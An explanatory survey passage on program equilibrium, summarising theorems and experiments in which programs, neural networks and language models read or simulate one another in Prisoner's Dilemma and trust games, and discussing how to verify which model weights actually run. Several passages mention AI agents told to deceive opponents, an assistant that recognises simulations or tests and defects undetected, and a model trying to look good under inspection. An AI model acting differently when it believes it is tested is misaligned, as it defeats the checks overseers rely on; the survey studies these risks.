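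More natural measures rule out such unequal agreements. Suppose a measure treats both players alike and never rates a program as closer to another program than to its own copy. Suppose also that a player can take any action while appearing as different as possible from the opponent, so a high reading can't be used to predict the player's action. Then, in a symmetric game whose payoffs are sums of separate effects, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Roughly, a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's program.

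Players who can read each other's full code can also sustain an agreement that gives Row 2.5 and Column 0.5. If they see only a suitable measure of how similar their programs are, they can still cooperate but can't sustain this agreement, so less information can lead to a more definite prediction.

These theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that programs would learn to reach them. In 2023 the researchers tested this by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network had to produce a mathematical function rather than choose "cooperate" or "defect". The function helped the opponent if it was close to one target and helped the network itself if it was close to another. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection gave each −5. Each network received a noisy measure of how much its outputs differed from the other's. The networks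 took turns training, each adjusting its weights to do better against the other's current version.

Networks that started from random weights learned to defect. Over 26 runs they averaged −5.26, slightly worse than full defection because they imitated the target imperfectly. When each network was first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative result, and the average over all 28 runs was −2.77. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

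Neither unprepared network had a reason to start cooperating with similar opponents, because defection is the best reply to any opponent that ignores similarity. The prepared networks cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly lost some of that cooperation as they trained against each other. Training against randomly generated networks also prepares a network poorly for a capable opponent that has learned to defect. The experiments show that learning can reach these equilibria in one artificial game when the networks are prepared first.

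### Paying to look

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players can gain by defecting, so each needs some information about the other. In some games only one player has to be readable. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

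| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble gets more by having it defect. Alice therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and both get 0.

Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the code for Alice to simulate the assistant at a cost of *c*. If she simulates it, she learns exactly what it will do and trusts it only if it will cooperate. If the assistant always cooperated, Alice could avoid the cost by trusting it without simulating, but Bobble would then have it defect. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. Let *d* be the probability that the assistant defects and *s* the probability that Alice simulates rather than trusting blindly.

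- Alice averages 25(1 − *d*) − *c* by simulating and 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* by trusting blindly. These are equal when *d* = *c*/100.
- Bobble gets 25 if the assistant cooperates and averages 150(1 − *s*) if it defects. These are equal when *s* = 5/6.

If simulation costs 7, the assistant defects 7% of the time, Alice's average payoff is 16.25 and Bobble's is 25. The best equilibrium for both players changes with the cost as follows.

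| Cost of simulation | What Alice does | How often the assistant defects | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (someone pays her to look) | Always simulates | Never | 25 − *c* | 25 |
| Between 0 and 20 | Simulates 5/6 of the time, otherwise trusts | *c*/100 | 25 − 1.25*c* | 25 |
| Above 20 | Walks out | At least 20% | 0 | 0 |

When simulation costs between 0 and 20, lowering the cost makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She has to simulate exactly often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her cost. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, also survives in this range, because even a low-cost simulation isn't worthwhile if she expects Bobble to defect nearly every time.

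Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the player who might be simulated could visibly commit to an action. Then, except in some games with ties, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both than any of the original ones, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

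The result requires the simulation to be reliable. If Bobble can swap the code after Alice has tested it, or if the assistant can recognise a simulation, Bobble can deviate undetected and Alice is no better off than she was without the simulation.

### When the option to look does harm

Being able to simulate an opponent can make a player worse off. In this game from the same paper, Row can choose to simulate Column.

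| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row plays down and gets 2. But if Row simulates Column and plays the best reply, Column's choice determines Row's. Left leads to down, which gives Column 1, while right leads to up, which gives Column 2. Column therefore plays right, and Row gets only 1. When simulation is free, this is a second equilibrium. If someone pays Row to simulate, it is the only equilibrium. As in Chicken, a player who is known to read the other's program and play the best reply can end up worse off for doing so.

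Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose Row proposes a joint business that would bring Row and Column 100 each. Column would keep its share in a password-protected account. If Row guessed the password, Row would get 200 and Column would lose 10, but a wrong guess would send Row to jail. Without simulation, Row wouldn't risk a guess, so Column accepts the proposal. If Row could easily simulate Column, Row could learn the password by simulating how Column chooses it. Column expects this and refuses, so neither gets the 100. Both would prefer simulation to be too difficult for Row to use.

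In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the player who uses it. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the players gain only if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff, but not by too much. One player would be treated unfairly if simulation never happened, and the other if it always did, so the unfairly treated player would opt out in either case.

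### Seeing the odds but not the action

Alice's simulation revealed exactly what the assistant would do, even if the assistant chose at random. In practice, an agent may have a source of randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if a simulation reveals only the probability of each action.

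In their version of the trust game, Bob submits a robot. If Alice trusts it, both get 20 if it cooperates, and Bob takes 100 from Alice if it defects. When the robot cooperates with probability *p*, trusting it is worth

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100

to Alice, which is positive as long as *p* is above 5/6. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. Bob can keep lowering *p* until it reaches 5/6, where trust is worth nothing to her. She then gets no return on the cost of simulating, so she stops, and without simulation she walks out as before.

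Alice sees every change in *p*, but her action stays the same until *p* falls below 5/6, so small changes don't reduce Bob's payoff. The low-transparency experiments had a similar problem, because the probabilities changed too little to affect what the programs did. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's action before choosing its own, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

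It helps if Alice can respond to smaller changes. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and Bob takes 25 from her if it defects. Alice now switches from full to partial trust when *p* falls below 15/17, or about 88%. At that point, trusting the robot is still worth about 5.9 to her. Bob gets more when she trusts the robot fully, so he has a reason not to lower *p* any further.

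If simulating Bob's robot reduces Alice's payoff by 2, the game has an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and trusts partially the rest of the time. When she simulates, she trusts the 88% robot fully and walks out on the one that always defects. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get 0 without simulation.

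Kovařík and colleagues show that when cooperation depends on some privacy, a weaker simulation that reveals only the odds of each action can leave the players better off than an exact prediction would. In the password example, Row would learn that Column picks its password at random but not which password it picks, so Column could safely join the business.

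## Experiments with language models, and what readable weights provide

The theorems about readable programs establish which programs would cooperate, but not whether anyone can write a program that reads its opponents well. In 2013, members of the LessWrong forum tested this with a tournament. Contestants wrote programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. It played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program, but not against a copy of itself. The contestant whose program had the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

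### Why random programs won

Twenty-one programs entered the tournament. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random.

Luck strongly affected this result. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader of the forum later reran the tournament 100 times, and two other programs had the highest average scores.

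| Contestant | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Copied its simulated opponent's move if the opponent passed a test, but defected in every match of the original tournament |
| Margaret Sy (winner) | 39 | 35.0 | Defected about 80% of the time, at random |
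| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Tossed a fair coin |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Tossed a fair coin |

The best programs that read code beat the random ones on average, but mainly by defecting. Quinn's program waited nine seconds so that opponents that simulated it would run out of time. The delay made them lose a point and gained Quinn nothing. That would serve no purpose in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but it makes sense when only the highest total wins a prize.

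Four of the 21 programs randomised, and simulating such a program shows only what it did in that run. Simulations also failed for technical reasons. One program crashed whenever its opponent's code contained an instruction to run other code. Many contestants didn't know Scheme well, and one of them submitted CooperateBot partly for that reason. The contestants who wrote complicated programs had mostly prepared for equally complicated opponents, and spent their effort on tricks that simple programs never triggered. The program that came last cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine", but selbram's program defected.

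The rules also prevented the easiest kind of cooperation. Contestants couldn't share code, and no program played against a copy of itself, so a CliqueBot would have had no program to cooperate with.

Defection did best on average, as the game tree predicts. This is also consistent with the program model, where defection is the best reply to opponents whose actions don't depend on your code. Few of these programs could read an opponent well enough to reward it for cooperating.

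### Reading a strategy without running it

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, including code. It can often work out what a program does without running it or searching for a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how reliably models do this, using 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict from each program's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

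Names such as "TitForTat" would reveal the answer, so the researchers removed all comments and tested the models on three versions of the code. The first kept the original names, the second replaced the names of the strategies, and the third scrambled every name in the program.

| Model | Original names | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
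| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models therefore understood the logic of the code and didn't just recognise names. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80%. As in the 2013 tournament, programs that randomised were harder to predict.

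The best-scoring model still misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs. Newer models would probably do better, but the test is easier than a program game. The opponent in the test always cooperates, whereas FairBot has to predict what another program will do after that program reads FairBot's code.

### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, both using the language model Kimi K2, write Python programs to play against each other. In each match, the programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. The agents then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new programs for the next match. The researchers did ten runs of ten matches each.

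They gave the agents one of three instructions. Selfish agents had to maximise their own score, cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead the opponent when it helped. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour, but loses 2 if the opponent takes it.

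Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner judged exploitation by the agents' payoffs. Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally did best against cooperative agents. Cooperative agents earned less against selfish and deceptive opponents than against each other, but these losses were moderate, and deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. After the first match, about 90% of programs showed some sign of responding to the opponent's previous one.

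But the programs themselves examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. They grew more complex in the Coin Game, where one deceptive agent wrote a program that considered each of its possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result.

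Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over the whole population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three types of agent, whereas in a true program equilibrium no player could do better by submitting any other program.

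The results in the Prisoner's Dilemma fit neither model well. The matches had a fixed length, so the game-tree model predicts defection in every round if the agents took the last round into account. Tit for tat doesn't fit that prediction, and the program model doesn't explain it either, because tit for tat responds to past moves rather than to code. The agents behaved more like people who meet repeatedly and don't think much about the end.

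### Replying to code with code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had a language model write programs in response to other programs. They wanted to replace neural networks, which other agents can't easily interpret, with source code that a language model can read. One agent's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes a program for the other agent. The researchers run the two programs together and return any errors and the score to the model, which revises its code. Then the agents swap roles.

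In every task both agents gained from the same outcomes, so neither had a reason to defect or deceive. Three of the tasks were small coordination games. In one of them, the Climbing Game, the players get the payoff in the cell they jointly choose:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

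A player who plays the exact best reply to the other's program could get stuck here. If Column always plays 2, Row's best reply is also 2, and neither player can then get more than 7 by switching alone. But the agents immediately settled on 11 each, and they quickly found the best outcome in the other two coordination games.

They did less well in a game where two agents move around a grid and must pick up each item of food together. Some programs came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages. At some steps the code didn't run. The method keeps the best pair of programs it has found, which in this game came from step 16.

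Lin and colleagues present the method as a practical form of program equilibrium. But the programs that o4-mini writes don't read the opponent's code, although o4-mini itself does. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such programs could only choose an action or randomise, and the best reply to any of them would be to defect. The experiment therefore can't distinguish program equilibrium from a game tree, which also predicts that players with the same interests will coordinate if one can see the other's plan before choosing.

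### Strategies in plain English

If a language model has to interpret the code anyway, players could write their strategies in ordinary language instead. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested nine short strategies written this way. In each round, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

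Glass assumes that each further unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing then gives each player a payoff of 3.43, while taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the other player 0. Every pair plays twice, swapping roles, and the total payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gets 7.55 by taking from someone who shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take, and 3.43 by sharing with someone who takes.

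| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative strategies, unless they are too generous to exploiters | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that reciprocate | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
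| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Strategies that depend in a non-trivial way on the other player | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

This fits the program model. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it, even though taking would always earn the dictator more if the other player's decision were already settled. Everyone choosing Selfish is still an equilibrium, just as everyone choosing DefectBot is. The ranking also depends on which strategies were included, since seven of the nine respond to what they read.

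Cooperative strategies don't always cooperate with each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards exploiters, and Chivalry takes from the coalition for doing so. When Glass simulated populations with strong selection, about 80% of starting points led to a mixture of Mirror, Conditional cooperator and the coalition, in which Generous almost disappeared. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry protected Generous. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, so which outcome a population reached hardly affected the total payoff.

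### Changing the judge

Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in the main tournament. Glass then repeated them with two other language models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were all over borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter was too generous to exploiters for the coalition to share with it.

However, high agreement among the judges doesn't guarantee the same winner. They disagreed about how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other. In the main tournament, Chivalry took from Conditional cooperator. If Chivalry had shared instead, Conditional cooperator would have gained 3.43 and moved from fourth place to first.

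The judge also settles cases that the strategies leave open. When Mirror meets its own copy, its text is consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. FairBot avoids a similar circularity through Löb's theorem, and grounded FairBot through a small chance of cooperating without a simulation, but Mirror's text contains nothing comparable. In a transcript that Glass published, Claude Opus 4.6 compared copies of Mirror with tit for tat and concluded that they would share with each other. Glass thinks this is probably what someone writing such a strategy intends. But another judge could read the text correctly and conclude that both would take, so some of the cooperation comes from the judge rather than the strategies.

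### Telling models that the opponent is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models even less to read. Nine models each received a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the opponent, then chose an action in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model made every decision ten times.

Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had happened by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout.

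The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They often argued that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff. Kundu and colleagues turn this argument into an equilibrium concept. A player who considers switching to another action expects the opponent to make the same switch with probability *b*. With this report's usual payoffs, a player who gives up mutual cooperation to defect then expects

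3(1 − *b*) + 0 × *b*

This is no more than the payoff of 2 from cooperating if *b* is at least 1/3. With the payoffs in the experiment, the threshold is 1/2.

Neither the tree model nor the program model predicts this cooperation. The researchers chose the score, and it stayed the same whatever the language model did. The language model could therefore defect without changing anything its opponent saw, so under both models of the game it should defect. The cooperation fits evidential decision theory better, since a player who follows that theory treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar opponent will do.

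That reasoning depends on what the score measures. In a further test, the researchers told five models which set of questions the score came from, and this made little difference. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

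Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores, either by measuring how often two models gave the same answers or by asking one model to judge how similar it was to the other. The judging model saw the other's answers and explanations, but not its own answers. The table shows the average payoff when the models then played each other, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2.

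| Questions behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the expert questions, and they defected almost every time when the similarity score reflected this. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as much more alike and cooperated more. An agent could exploit models that judge similarity this way by sounding like them. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on similarity signals that nobody can verify.

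### Whether the published model is the one that runs

Two AI systems can play a program game outside an experiment only if three conditions hold. The code shown must be the code that runs, a reader must be able to predict its behavior, and its owner must not be able to replace it after it has been read. In the tournaments, the organisers met the first and last conditions by running the submitted text themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list as a limitation of their study the assumption that agents can fully read each other's code.

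When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. Readers can also check whether two copies are identical by comparing their *cryptographic fingerprints*. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. But none of this shows which weights produced a particular decision on the company's computers.

*Hardware attestation* can help. A chip records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret key stored inside it. The reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume nobody has tampered with the chip. A *cryptographic proof of inference* requires less trust. The company attaches to each output a proof that a model with a certain fingerprint produced it from a certain input, and the reader can check the proof without running the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than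 producing the output, so the method is hard to use with large models.

The weights are also only part of the program. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A company that proves which weights it used but hides the instructions can still tell the model to defect, just as one unreadable line of code can override all the others. An attestation or proof therefore has to cover everything that affects the decision.

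### From weights to a prediction

Readable weights are enough for CliqueBot, which only has to check whether two files are identical. But they worsen its main weakness, which is that it fails to recognize agents that behave the same way but have different code. Lin and colleagues point out that rearranging a network's internal units can change the list of weights without changing the network's behavior. Training the same kind of network twice from different starting points can also produce similar behavior with completely different weights.

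Lin and colleagues also doubt that one neural network could take another's weights as input. A network may have billions of weights, and if each network has to be large enough to read the other, both have to keep growing. The researchers see no workable solution at present.

Running a copy is easier. If a model's output doesn't depend on chance and the reader knows its entire input, one run shows what it will do. If chance plays a part, repeated runs can estimate how often it takes each action. A model that defects in 1% of matches has about a 5% chance of never defecting in 300 independent runs. If the model can tell a test from a real match, no number of tests can establish what it will do in a real match.

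Weights thus support programs like grounded FairBot, though every run in their chains of simulations could involve a large network.

However, having a model's weights doesn't provide the proofs that DupocBot needs. Running the model shows what it does for one input and one set of random numbers, while a proof can cover every input and every set of random numbers. Researchers can formally verify some properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an image won't change how a network classifies it. But this gets much harder as networks grow, and even expressing "this model will cooperate" as a precise condition on a language model's calculations is difficult.

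*Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's output from the calculations inside it. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This can provide evidence about why a model cooperated in the cases they examined, but it guarantees nothing about other cases. Glass adds that the model may be trying to look good in these tests.

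One way around the problem is to have the language model write a short program that makes the decision. Other players then only need to read the program, as in the experiments of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. They suggest that such code might even be formally verified, though they didn't attempt it. A drawback is that the programs worked less reliably once the task became complicated, as in the food-gathering game.

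### Keeping the inspected program in place

Inspecting a program is worth little if its owner can rewrite it in response. Lin and colleagues let each agent rewrite its program after reading the other's. This does no harm when both agents want the same outcome, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that could rewrite its program last would make it defect whenever doing so didn't change the other program's action.

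Fingerprints can stop players from adapting their programs to what they read. Both players publish a fingerprint of their program before either reveals the program. Each player therefore commits to a program without having seen the other's, as the program game requires, and anyone can check that a revealed program matches its fingerprint.

Inspecting a model doesn't force its owner to run it. An attestation made during the inspection doesn't either, because the owner could load different software an hour later. Each decision has to come with proof that the inspected model made it, and the other player needs some remedy if that proof is missing. A smart contract can hold a small program that nobody can change, but a large neural network is far too big to run on a blockchain. The contract could instead hold a deposit that the owner loses if the decision arrives without proof.

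In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, so a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to deter defection. But if the contract can observe the players' actions, it can fine anyone who defects, so nobody needs to read the weights.
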